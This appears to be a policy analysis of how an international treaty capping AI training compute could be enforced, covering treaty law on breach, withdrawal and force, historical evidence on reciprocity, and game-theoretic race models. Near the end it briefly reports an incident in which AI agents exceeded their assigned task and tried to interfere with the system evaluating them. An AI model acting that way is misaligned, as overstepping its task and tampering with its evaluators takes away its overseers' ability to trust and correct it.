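The argument is much less convincing for a small breach. The commission wanted the category to be narrow and pointed out that not every breach of such a treaty undermines everyone else's performance. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had already used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B. A run of 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, smaller than either, would violate an essential provision, and so count as a material breach, without radically changing any other party's position, though a run a thousand times larger might well do so.

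The table shows how much depends on the classification. It assumes that A has given any notice the law requires.

| A's response | If the duty runs pair by pair | If one breach releases everyone | If B did nothing wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| Stop selling chips to B | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful unless a treaty requires the sales |
| Stop sharing data with B | Lawful if proportionate | Lawful if proportionate | Breach by A |
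| Start a forbidden training run | Breach towards the other parties | Lawful if A has suspended the treaty | Breach by A |
| Give notice of withdrawal | Lawful on the treaty's terms | Lawful on the treaty's terms | Lawful on the treaty's terms |
| Bomb the building | Unlawful except in self-defence | Unlawful except in self-defence | Unlawful |

On either reading, A could not justify its own training run as a countermeasure, because countermeasures excuse only the breach of duties owed to the violator, and A owes compliance with the cap to every other party as well. Without leaving the treaty, A could lawfully exceed the cap only by suspending it for itself under Article 60. If A has that right, so does every other party. Under the reading that gives A the most freedom, one violation could therefore allow dozens of states to suspend the cap.

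Negotiators can settle the point in advance, because Article 60 does not override a treaty's own provisions on breach. They could, for instance, allow a party to suspend the cap only after a violation above a stated size, and then to go no higher than the level the violator had reached.

### Leaving on the ground of supreme interests

A government that cannot prove another state broke the treaty may find it easier to leave than to make the accusation. A state may withdraw on the treaty's own terms or with the consent of all the parties. If the treaty has no exit clause, a state generally cannot leave on its own unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies that they did. A state that leaves under either exception must give at least twelve months' notice.

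A state may also invoke a fundamental change of circumstances, but the commission kept this ground narrow in its *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) because circumstances always change and any government can claim that they have. The change must affect an essential basis of the state's consent and radically transform its remaining obligations, and the parties must not have foreseen it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests the rule might apply if a country outside the treaty gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the parties had. That would be difficult to argue because people drafting AI treaties already foresee this possibility.

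Arms control treaties usually contain a supreme-interests clause like the one in the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which lets a state withdraw "if it decides" that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. This leaves the judgement largely to the departing state, though others may still dispute the result. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the non-proliferation treaty in 1993 and suspended it one day before it was due to take effect. When North Korea revived the withdrawal in 2003, it argued that it needed to give only one more day's notice. Many parties still do not recognise the withdrawal, and the United States regards North Korea as in violation of the treaty.

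Scher and colleagues use the same formula but require twelve months' notice and add conditions that they did not find in earlier treaties. During that year the departing state would have to help the others ensure it could not build dangerous AI afterwards. It would hand over or disable its advanced chipmaking equipment and every cluster of more than sixteen H100s or their equivalent. The Vienna Convention lets a treaty attach such conditions to withdrawal. But a government that is leaving because it thinks its survival depends on advanced AI has little reason to dismantle its data centres during the notice period.

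Finke recommends that parties give four months' notice before withdrawing from the treaty. The period is meant to let them leave in time to stay ahead of a country outside the treaty that has obtained enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build the facilities. Finke chose four months because the fastest of the largest data centres completed so far took about that long to build, although developers plan to take at least twelve. Finke places four months at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 international agreements that Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau analysed in 2010, so roughly seven in ten required longer notice.

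Twelve months' notice protects the remaining parties by giving them time to inspect, negotiate and prepare, while four months' notice protects a departing party by letting it respond to an outsider before it loses its lead. Finke's figure also depends on a much higher cap than the MIRI draft's, one at which a training run needs about as much computing power as one American data centre contributes to a leading model. At the draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP, a thousand H100s would be enough, and a country that already had them could finish a run in a few weeks, before even the shorter notice period expired.

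A short notice period also helps the remaining parties less if the departing state has kept its hardware. On the day the notice ended, a data centre with 100,000 H100s running at half speed could perform 10^24 FLOP in about six hours. The departing state's obligations regarding its chips during the notice period may therefore matter more than the period's length.

Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. But after a minimum term of about fourteen years, any party could end that treaty with two years' notice and without giving a reason, and Japan did. The treaty is better evidence for delaying withdrawal than for ruling it out. Finke's proposed agreement also has a fixed term. It would lapse after five years unless the parties extended it or agreed on conditions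 for relaxing the cap.

### Agreeing in advance to the use of force

Article XII of the MIRI draft would allow a more drastic response than leaving the treaty. A party with "credible evidence" that somebody is developing superintelligence, or is about to start, could take "Protective Actions" against them, ranging from cyber sabotage and the seizure of chips to military strikes on data centres. These actions would have to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, normally after the party had tried sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. The attacking state would have to say publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and it could not use the threat as a pretext for taking territory or changing a regime. The other parties would promise not to retaliate. The Executive Council would review the action only afterwards.

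Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar treaties usually leave such threats unspoken, but they prefer to be explicit because they think the agreement depends on deterrence, which works better when everyone knows what will follow a violation. Writing the power down also lets them restrict it. They cite as precedents the Stuxnet virus that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Their legal basis is the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. They argue that superintelligence would threaten every state, wherever it was built, and that it might arrive too quickly for anyone to wait.

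The UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the necessary measures. Training a model is not an armed attack. Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first when an attack is imminent. But the traditional test, from an exchange between the United States and Britain in the 1840s, requires the need to be so urgent that there is no time to deliberate. Article XII would apply much earlier, when a state was about to begin work on a technology that might later cause a disaster nobody intended.

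Earlier cases do not support such a broad reading. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to prevent Iraq from making nuclear weapons, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a violation of the Charter. In 2005 the International Court of Justice held that Article 51 does not permit states to use force beyond its strict limits to protect "perceived security interests". Powerful states sometimes use force anyway, as in the strikes on Iran and Iraq, but many governments and lawyers considered those operations illegal.

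Defenders of Article XII could reply that these rules assume a victim can survive the first attack. If superintelligence could kill everyone, the last chance to act might come before anything resembling an attack. Some lawyers judge imminence by whether a state would have another opportunity to defend itself. This is the most promising argument for the clause, but it requires a change in the law as most states understand it, and it depends on a forecast about AI that the accused state would presumably reject.

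Consent is a different defence. Under the 2001 articles, an act that a state has validly consented to does not wrong that state, and the parties would all have consented to Article XII when they joined. A government can lawfully invite foreign troops onto its territory, but A would be relying on a promise made years earlier, against a government that now objected. The 1960 treaty guaranteeing the independence of Cyprus gave Britain, Greece and Turkey a right to "take action" if someone overturned the constitutional order there. Turkey invoked this right when it invaded in 1974, and its troops remain on the island. States still disagree about whether the clause ever covered force.

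Consent also cannot excuse the violation of a *peremptory norm*, a rule so basic that states cannot contract out of it. The standard example is the ban on aggression. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty that conflicts with such a norm when it is made is void, and the convention does not allow the offending clause to be removed to save the rest. If Article XII conflicted with a peremptory norm, the whole treaty would be void, including the training cap. A court would probably avoid this result by reading the article as permitting only what the Charter already allows, and lawyers disagree about whether every use of force violates a peremptory norm. Even so, Article XII would let B argue that the cap had never bound it.

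Consent cannot justify measures against countries that never joined, yet Article XII covers them too. It also covers former parties, and Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions the Security Council imposed on North Korea in 2006, after its withdrawal from the non-proliferation treaty. Those sanctions were binding because the UN Charter obliges members to carry out the council's decisions. A coalition acting without the council would lack that authority, and if it forced a country to sign the agreement by threatening to bomb it, that country's consent would be void.

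The clause might not apply to the dispute between A and B even on its own terms. It permits Protective Actions against activities "aimed at developing or deploying ASI", and B's company may have wanted only a better commercial model. A would have to show that the company had exceeded the cap and was working towards superintelligence. If A bombed the building and was wrong about either, it would have used force against a state that had not attacked anyone.

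## What the record shows about reciprocity and compliance

International law lets a state respond to a breach, but that does not show that the prospect of a response makes governments comply. The largest body of evidence comes from wars. Armies that are already fighting cannot deter each other by threatening war, so if a treaty on prisoners or poison gas restrains them, it is probably partly because they fear the same treatment in return. Arms control offers fewer cases, but they involve rival powers watching each other in peacetime. In both fields, states have often matched each other's conduct, but it is harder to establish how much the treaties contributed.

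### A century of conduct in war

Morrow tested whether reciprocity enforces the laws of war in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) and later in a book, *Order within Anarchy* (2014). The 2009 draft chapters set out the evidence in detail. Morrow and a team of assistants covered the wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion, which began in 1899, to the 1991 Gulf War. They split each war into pairs of enemies that actually fought each other and examined each side's conduct separately, so France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War is one case and Germany's treatment of French prisoners is another.

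The study covers nine issues: aerial bombing, ceasefires, chemical and biological weapons, civilians, cultural property, conduct at sea, prisoners of war, the wounded, and declarations of war. Morrow analysed declarations separately because they arise only when fighting starts, so the other side cannot respond in kind.

For each case, the researchers scored the severity and frequency of violations, each from 1 to 4, then multiplied the two scores and grouped the results into four levels. "Full compliance" means that they found no violations, and "high compliance" that violations were minor or infrequent. "Low compliance" means that major violations were common, and "noncompliance" that an army more or less ignored the rule. "High compliance" is a generous category, since it could include an army that occasionally murdered its prisoners. Of the 947 cases with usable evidence, 41 percent showed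 full compliance, 32 percent high compliance, 21 percent low compliance and 6 percent noncompliance.

Morrow also compared the two sides of each pair. The table converts those counts, which cover 1,066 cases, into percentages.

| Enemy's compliance | Own compliance: full | High | Low | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 69% | 27% | 4% | 1% |
| High | 25% | 52% | 18% | 5% |
| Low | 7% | 39% | 41% | 12% |
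| None | 3% | 37% | 40% | 20% |

The two sides had the same level of compliance in 54 percent of cases, compared with about 33 percent if their conduct were unrelated. They were more than one level apart in only 7 percent of cases, compared with 22 percent by chance. But this was not tit-for-tat, because when one side ignored a rule completely, the other did the same in only a fifth of cases.

Two armies can behave alike without reacting to each other, for instance because the war is unusually bitter. Morrow's statistical models therefore control for the issue, the intensity of the war, the balance of power and several other factors. Even with these controls, the models overestimate reciprocity because each side's conduct influences the other's. In a technical companion chapter, Morrow tried to remove this bias by replacing the enemy's actual conduct with a prediction based on other variables.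 Reciprocity appeared in all twelve versions of that test, though few suitable variables were available for the predictions.

The scores describe whole wars, so they cannot show who responded to whom. Morrow's dates of first violations give some evidence of this. Once one side had broken a rule, the other had about a five-in-six chance of breaking it within five days and a 95 percent chance within a month. By comparison, a state had only about a 15 percent chance of committing a first violation during the opening month of a war. Some of these quick responses may have been coincidences, since a battle gives both armies their first opportunity to kill prisoners at the same time.

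### What ratification added

After controlling for other factors, Morrow found that ratification by both sides strengthened reciprocity, measured as how much worse a state behaved towards an enemy that ignored the rules than towards one that mostly kept them. A simple comparison without those controls suggests that ratification hardly mattered, since armies complied fully in 42 percent of cases when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty and in 39 percent when they had not.

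| Strength of response when both sides have ratified | Democracy | Nondemocracy |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with neither having ratified | 26% stronger | 43% stronger |
| Compared with only the responding state having ratified | 162% stronger | 117% stronger |

The larger figures come from the comparison with one-sided ratification, which had the weakest reciprocity and the worst overall compliance in the study. On a simple average, enemies that had both stayed outside a treaty matched each other's conduct as closely as enemies that had both joined. This suggests that reciprocity can operate without a treaty, and that an arrangement binding only one of two rivals is especially fragile.

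Democracies committed more violations than nondemocracies among states that had not ratified a treaty, but fewer among states that had. Aerial bombing explains about a third of the bad record of democracies that had not ratified, because democracies carried out most of the large bombing campaigns and Morrow counts no treaty on bombing as ever having been in force. Nondemocracies that ratified showed no real increase in restraint unless the enemy had ratified too.

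Morrow expected states to respond more strongly to clear violations than to disputed ones. They did so only when the two sides had not both ratified the treaty. When both had ratified, clarity made no detectable difference, but there were only ten cases of seriously disputed violations, and compliance was full or high in all of them. The draft's conclusion that states respond more strongly to clear violations is therefore broader than its estimates support.

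### Which rules held

The issue mattered as much as anything the enemy did. From best compliance to worst, Morrow's ranking is:

1. Chemical and biological weapons
2. Ceasefires
3. Conduct at sea
4. Aerial bombing
5. Cultural property
6. Treatment of the wounded
7. Prisoners of war
8. Civilians

Neither side violated the rules on chemical and biological weapons in 79 of 102 pairs. The same was true of the rules on civilians in only 2 of 90 pairs.

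Morrow attributes this ranking to how easily individual soldiers can break a rule. Soldiers need commanders to supply poison gas, but any soldier with a rifle can shoot a civilian. The victim's government then cannot tell whether the enemy ordered the killing or merely failed to prevent it, and may retaliate against a government that was trying to comply. But restraint on gas was sometimes easy because some states had no chemical weapons. The researchers counted these states as compliant, assuming they could have acquired some.

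Reciprocity also requires a victim that can retaliate. Italy bombed Ethiopian civilians in 1935, when Ethiopia had too few aircraft to respond, and Japan used gas against China, which had no gas of its own. Morrow lists seventeen serious early violations that the model did not predict. He judges that in at least eleven of these, the violator stood to gain even if the victim retaliated.

States seldom seem to have answered a violation on one issue with a violation on another, such as bombing cities because the enemy mistreated prisoners. Morrow looked for such links between 28 combinations of issues. Five passed a loose statistical test, but chance alone would produce about three, and two of the five were in the opposite direction from the one expected. Morrow calls the separations between issues firewalls. They would allow one rule to survive the collapse of another, although the evidence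 for them is weak.

### Whether humanitarian law still rests on reciprocity

The parties to the Geneva Conventions of 1949 promised to respect them "in all circumstances", whatever the enemy did. Bryan Peeler, a political scientist at the University of Manitoba, argues in *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* (2025) that governments never stopped expecting restraint in return. For example, the United States and Britain objected to giving irregular fighters prisoner-of-war status under a 1977 protocol because those fighters might not reciprocate.

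The conventions retain some reciprocity. A party fighting a state that has not joined owes it the conventions' protections only if that state accepts and applies the conventions. Peeler's dissertation identifies many expectations of reciprocity in humanitarian law, then examines how American governments used them regarding prisoners in Vietnam and in the "war on terror".

In *Reciprocity Without Retaliation* (2026), Peeler distinguishes immediate exchange, such as the prisoner swaps between Russia and Ukraine, from diffuse reciprocity and from strategic reciprocity, in which a state shows restraint to protect its legitimacy, its alliances or its later claims to good treatment. Peeler treats both sides of the American debate over the Geneva protections after the attacks of 11 September 2001 as appeals to reciprocity. Some Americans wanted to drop the protections because terrorists did not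 observe them. Senator John McCain, a former prisoner of war, wanted to keep them partly so that the United States could demand them for its own soldiers.

That definition is so wide that evidence against it would be hard to find. If a government retaliates, it is practising specific reciprocity, and if it refuses to, it may be practising one of the other two kinds. Much of what Peeler calls strategic reciprocity is also what Guzman calls reputation. Peeler is more persuasive on the narrower point that unconditional legal duties have not removed conditional expectations.

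German prison camps in the Second World War show how hard it can be to separate reciprocity from other motives. About 4 percent of prisoners from the Western powers died in them, compared with 57 percent of Soviet prisoners, according to figures from Morrow's book that the law professor Adam Chilton repeats in a review, *Gaming the Laws of War*. Chilton presents this as the clearest illustration of Morrow's theory, because the Western powers had ratified the prisoner-of-war treaty and the Soviet Union had not. But Nazi leaders regarded Slavs as racially inferior and planned a war of annihilation in the east. In July 1941 the Soviet government offered to observe the older Hague rules if Germany did, and Germany refused. This case better fits Peeler's observation that the worst crimes often follow when one side considers the other unworthy of reciprocity.

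### New START

Russia and the United States ran something close to an experiment in graduated reciprocity under New START. The treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads from 2018, allowed each up to eighteen on-site inspections a year, and required regular exchanges of data. Inspections stopped during the pandemic, and Russia then refused to resume them. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine, but said Russia would keep to the numerical limits.

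The American government called the suspension legally invalid and responded in kind. It stopped giving Russia its half-yearly data, then withheld notices of missile movements and revoked Russian inspectors' visas. It announced these steps in advance and offered to reverse them if Russia complied. It did not exceed the warhead limit. American officials later judged that Russia had stayed close to the limit but might have slightly exceeded it at times in 2024. Both governments continued to notify each other of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

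Russia never resumed inspections, so the countermeasures failed in their legal purpose. They may still have prevented something worse, because neither government extended the dispute from information to warheads. But both lost much of what they knew about each other's forces. Satellites could still be used to count silos and submarines, but not to check how many warheads a missile carried, as inspectors had done. Each further year without inspections made it harder to confirm that both sides were keeping to the limits.

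Reciprocity could not extend New START past its expiry in February 2026. Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides discussed a successor. When the six months were up, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that no dialogue was taking place (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). Washington had turned down the Russian offer because it wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

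Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Reuters reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) that the statement also had no timetable, and that Putin said it would not force anyone to comply.

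Including China makes an equal exchange harder to define. China has more than 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Equal limits would let China build up while the other two cut, and equal cuts would leave China far behind. Trump told Fox News that when he asks China to stop building, China asks whether the United States will give up 2,000 weapons.

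### The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two governments had destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each continued to inspect the other's sites until 2001. Each gave up weapons it had already built, on the condition that the other did too.

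In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile. It did not name the missile, the 9M729, until 2017, partly to protect its intelligence sources. American officials said that Russia had tested it at long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some purposes, and at short range from a mobile one. Together, they said, the tests produced a mobile missile with a forbidden range. The allegation resembles A's complaint that B divided one large training run into several small ones.

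Russia said the missile could fly only 480 kilometres. In turn, it accused the United States of placing missile-defence launchers in Romania that could fire forbidden cruise missiles. The two governments discussed the accusations in the treaty's commission, a successor to the one under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but the commission had no power to settle them.

The Obama administration relied mainly on diplomacy. In 2017 the Trump administration sanctioned two Russian companies and began research, which the treaty permitted, on a comparable American missile. Neither step changed Russia's position. In February 2019 the United States suspended the treaty and gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and Russia suspended it the next day. The treaty ended in August, and sixteen days later the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have banned.

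If the American account is correct, the threat of reciprocity had failed to deter Russia long before 2019. The United States had no comparable missile ready to deploy, and would have needed allies willing to host one. Another reason to leave was that China, which had never joined the treaty, had built large numbers of such missiles. Leaving freed the United States from a ban that it believed only it was observing, but also left Russia legally free to deploy the disputed missile openly. Russia promised not to deploy such missiles in any region before the United States did, then dropped the promise in August 2025, citing American deployments.

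The US response under New START could stay small because Russia had withheld information and the United States could do the same. In the INF dispute, Russia's violation was a forbidden missile, so a response in kind would have meant another forbidden missile. For years, the available responses were either too weak to change Russia's conduct or strong enough to end the treaty.

### What a high rate of compliance proves

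The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that governments generally intend to keep the treaties they join, because they negotiate treaties to suit their interests and because officials find it easier to follow a rule than to reconsider it every day. They attributed most breaches to ambiguous text, to governments lacking the money or control to do what they promised, or to the time that changes at home take. On this view, a state with too few customs officers to stop smuggled refrigerants needs help more than punishment. Chayes and Chayes therefore preferred transparency, technical assistance and dispute settlement to sanctions, which they thought costly and rarely effective.

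In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom accepted that compliance with treaties is usually high, but argued that this is often because states agree to do little more than they would have done anyway. Almost every driver obeys a speed limit set above the speed at which people already drive, but their compliance doesn't show whether a lower limit would work without police. A treaty that requires larger changes in behavior usually makes cheating more profitable, so it needs a stronger threat of punishment.

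New START supports both sides of this argument. When it took effect in 2011, Russia declared 1,537 deployed warheads, already below the limit it had until 2018 to meet, so its compliance at that point did not show that the treaty had changed its behaviour. But the figure had risen to 1,796 by 2016, and Russia reduced it to 1,444 by the deadline. That reduction is better evidence that the treaty had an effect, although Russia might have retired some of those warheads anyway.

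The objection of Downs and colleagues undermines Morrow's finding that armies complied fully or highly in 73 percent of cases, because the rules may often have required little. It also undermines the excellent record on chemical weapons, at least for states that had none to use. The ranking of issues is also a doubtful measure of how well treaties work, because aerial bombing came fourth of eight with no treaty in force, ahead of prisoners of war, whom several treaties covered.

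The evidence for reciprocity is stronger. If the rules had required only what armies would have done anyway, there would be little reason for one army to behave worse when its enemy did. This pattern remains after Morrow controls for other factors, though it also appears where neither side had ratified.

The evidence that joint ratification improves compliance is less certain. States that expect to respect a rule are more likely to ratify it, so their compliance may partly reflect restraint they would have shown without the treaty. Morrow accepts much of this and regards ratification as a signal of a state's intentions. Chilton concludes that pressuring reluctant governments to ratify would be a mistake, because ratification would then reveal less about what they intend. Chilton adds that the signal is less informative now that nearly every state has joined the Geneva Conventions, and that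 Morrow's theory does not easily explain treaties on shared goods such as the climate.

The destruction of 2,692 missiles is the strongest evidence here that a treaty changed behaviour. Neither government would probably have eliminated a whole class of new weapons alone, and inspectors watched the destruction. The treaty's end also fits poorly with Chayes and Chayes's argument. Russia's complaint about the launchers in Romania did depend partly on ambiguous wording, but if the American account of the 9M729 is right, Russia understood the rule, could have obeyed it and decided that the missile was worth more than compliance.

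## Whether reciprocity can hold an AI treaty together

The United States and the Soviet Union could photograph each other's missile silos, and a few hidden missiles would not have won the Cold War for either. An AI treaty may have neither advantage. The case for relying on reciprocity to enforce one rests on four premises:

1. The other parties would see a breach in time to act.
2. They could respond before the cheater's gain became final.
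3. Their response would hurt the cheater more than it hurt them.
4. Governments control the companies and local authorities that would do the cheating.

If any of these is false, the threat of a response loses much of its force.

### Seeing a breach in time

Training a leading model takes a large data centre, which needs land, power and specialised equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists satellite and infrared images, suppliers' records, news reports and inspections as ways to find an undeclared data centre, but warns that one that is underwater or very well concealed would be hard to find with these methods. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), outsiders can detect a hidden facility of about 10,000 H100s. That figure comes from a single analysis, which did not establish how small a facility they could still find. Running at half speed, 10,000 H100s would reach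 the cap of 10^24 FLOP in a little over two days. The building in State B holds 1,000 H100s.

Detection would also get harder over time. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for four years, the need would fall by a factor of 81. A model that now takes a thousand H100s three weeks to train would then take about twelve H100s the same time, fewer than the sixteen that the MIRI draft lets anyone keep outside monitored facilities.

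This trend is one reason the draft restricts research as well as chips. Satellites can't detect an idea for a better training method, so Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Monitoring would be easier because few people have the skills to do this research, probably thousands or tens of thousands.

### Responding before the gain is final

A secret lead in AI may last even after the other side discovers it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model this problem with two competing firms and suggest that the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm chooses how fast to develop its technology. It can race, or it can keep to the pace of safety research, which advances at a fixed, slower speed. Once the leading AI model gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently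 end their profits. Each firm sees the other's progress only after a delay, when a finished model comes into use.

A firm that races in secret gains a lead that its rival never closes, even if the rival starts racing as soon as it finds out. If safety research moves half as fast as all-out development and the rival takes a year to find out, the lead is worth six months of all-out work. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when the risk of disaster is low, firms cannot sustain restraint, however short the delay in detecting a race. When the risk is high, they can sustain it however long the delay, and at intermediate risk they can sustain it only up to some maximum delay.

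The table applies their formula to invented numbers. In this example, a year of all-out development raises a firm's own profits by about half and cuts its rival's by 18 percent, safety research moves at half speed, and firms discount future profits at 25 percent a year.

| Yearly chance of disaster while models are ahead of safety research | Longest delay at which restraint can survive |
|---|---|
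| Below 9.5% | None |
| 10% | 4 months |
| 11% | 14 months |
| 12% | 2 years |
| 15% | 5½ years |
| Above 18% | Any |

These figures depend heavily on the inputs. Even so, a small change in how dangerous the firms think AI is can matter more than a large improvement in monitoring. A short delay does not guarantee restraint either, because both firms racing is also an equilibrium whatever the delay.

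A state that broke the treaty openly might need even less time. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the concern that their plan leaves the world's AI chips in place, so a country that defied it could build superintelligence before others could intervene. If states instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, such a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose the more permissive plan to preserve safe uses of AI, and they rely on strong verification and the will to enforce the rules.

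### Who the response would hurt

If State A joined the treaty mainly because it feared losing control of AI, State B would have little reason to believe that A would respond to a forbidden training run by B with one of its own.

Cutting off chip exports would be safer, but A's chipmakers would lose sales. The measure would also work only while B needed foreign chips. China still struggles to produce the most advanced chips at scale, but as its industry improves, the threat of a cutoff will do less to deter it from breaking a treaty.

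A could also sabotage the project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe rival states deterring one another from a dash for superintelligence by threatening to disable any project that attempts it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that this arrangement would be stable, because each state must be able to see and reach the other's projects, and they rate its risk of war as high. The Protective Actions in the MIRI draft would carry much the same danger. On the whole, A would have most reason to avoid the responses that would hurt B most.

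### Whether governments control those who would cheat

A threat against a government works only if that government can stop the forbidden conduct. In China, the central government leaves much day-to-day enforcement to local officials, whose careers depend on growth and investment. During the 2013–2017 national campaign against air pollution, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions, disabled monitors and delayed enforcement. That changed when Beijing sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed the local authorities.

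Local officials can protect AI companies in the same way. Anhui province backs the speech-recognition company iFlytek, and Guizhou has built an industry around cloud computing centres. Officials who value a company for the jobs and prestige it brings might warn it of an inspection or accept a doubtful safety assessment. China's two main AI regulators, the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Science and Technology, tend to enforce rules in campaigns, which miss some companies.

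Some treaty proposals would have each country set up a politically independent regulator, which is unrealistic under one-party rule. China's civil nuclear industry is a more promising model. Its regulators answer to ministries that the Party controls, but they are competent, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects Chinese facilities alongside them. An AI treaty could similarly ask for central inspection teams and regular foreign access.

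American companies can also lose control of what happens inside them. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents went beyond their assigned task and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. If a similar incident violated a treaty, the U.S. government might not learn of it before the Chinese government did.

Other parties may be unable to tell a breach the government ordered from one it failed to prevent. Scher and colleagues want them to have confidence that a government has neither overlooked nor hidden any chips. *How to Catch a GPU* leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. If a provincial official concealed the building in B, a small response from A might push B's government to take control of its provinces, while a large one might convince it that A had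 wanted to leave the treaty all along.

### When cheating might win outright

In the repeated games that political scientists use to study reciprocity, the victim always gets another turn. A state that gained a decisive lead in AI might never have to face one. Suppose its leaders value keeping the treaty at 100, being caught before they succeed at 40, and success at 200. If *p* is the chance of success, cheating pays when

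200p + 40(1 − p) > 100,

which means when *p* is above 60/160, or 0.375. A government could expect to fail more often than not and still gamble.

Sharing the benefits of safe AI could deter cheating better than a much larger penalty, because it makes keeping the treaty more valuable. Reducing the value of being caught from 40 to −100 raises the chance of success a cheater needs to 0.67. Raising the value of keeping the treaty from 100 to 150 would do slightly more, lifting it to 0.69.

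If leaders instead expect to lose control of the AI they build, and so value success at −500, cheating is worth 40 − 540p, which is below 100 for any p. Most leaders would presumably be unsure whether they would keep control, so the next table assumes that success is worth 200 if they do and −500 if they don't.

| Chance leaders give to losing control | Expected value of success | Chance of success needed for cheating to pay |
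|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 0.38 |
| 5% | 165 | 0.48 |
| 10% | 130 | 0.67 |
| 20% | 60 | Cheating never pays |

Above a threshold of one in seven, or about 14 percent, a government gains more from mutual restraint than from successful cheating, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Two governments with identical data centres and identical intelligence about each other could therefore face different incentives because they disagree about the technology.

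### Who expects a race and who expects restraint

People who expect an AI race think governments are, or believe they are, in a prisoner's dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples. The AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that each state has an incentive to keep going even if all would be better off stopping. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, warned that an American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. It noted that soon after a public statement called for a ban, Alibaba's chief executive announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

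Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reply that a race to superintelligence is a *trust dilemma*, in which each state prefers restraint if the other holds back but would rather race if the other races. In their example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so racing looks safer. An agreement that reduced the second figure below 10 percent would make restraint the better choice. The example depends on treating Chinese superiority as no worse than a loss of control, and on ignoring any extra benefit from winning.

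Roussel and colleagues' model assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of experts, and allows states to differ in ability. Suppose two equally capable states see no value in coming second and are moderately uncertain about what it takes to build superintelligence. By the model's formulas, both can stably pause if the harm from losing control is at least 0.76 times the value of a safe win. Neither would pause alone unless the harm exceeded about 2.2 times that value. If the two states are more certain about what it takes, the thresholds rise to about 1.6 and 8.9.

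Between the two thresholds, each state needs assurance that the other has stopped. Below that range both states race, and above it each stops for its own safety. When one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to overtake it. Reciprocity plays no part in the result because states in this model choose only once. A treaty could still matter by giving each state reason to believe that the other had stopped.

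Roussel and colleagues concede that there is little room for a moratorium now, but they think perceptions of the danger are moving in its favour. They cite opinion polls, statements by researchers and the creation of government safety institutes, among other evidence. Lab leaders have also changed their tone. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development of the most advanced AI, and several rivals voiced support, as Fudenberg and Koh note. Commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, describes similar concerns among lab leaders in both countries. But heads of state would decide whether to break a treaty, and polls and company statements don't show how risky they think that would be.

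### Verification

Better verification would mainly help parties see a breach in time, and it would also give them longer to respond. At a 10 percent yearly risk in the earlier table, cutting the delay from a year to three months would be enough to make restraint possible. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could have this effect by reporting on models before release.

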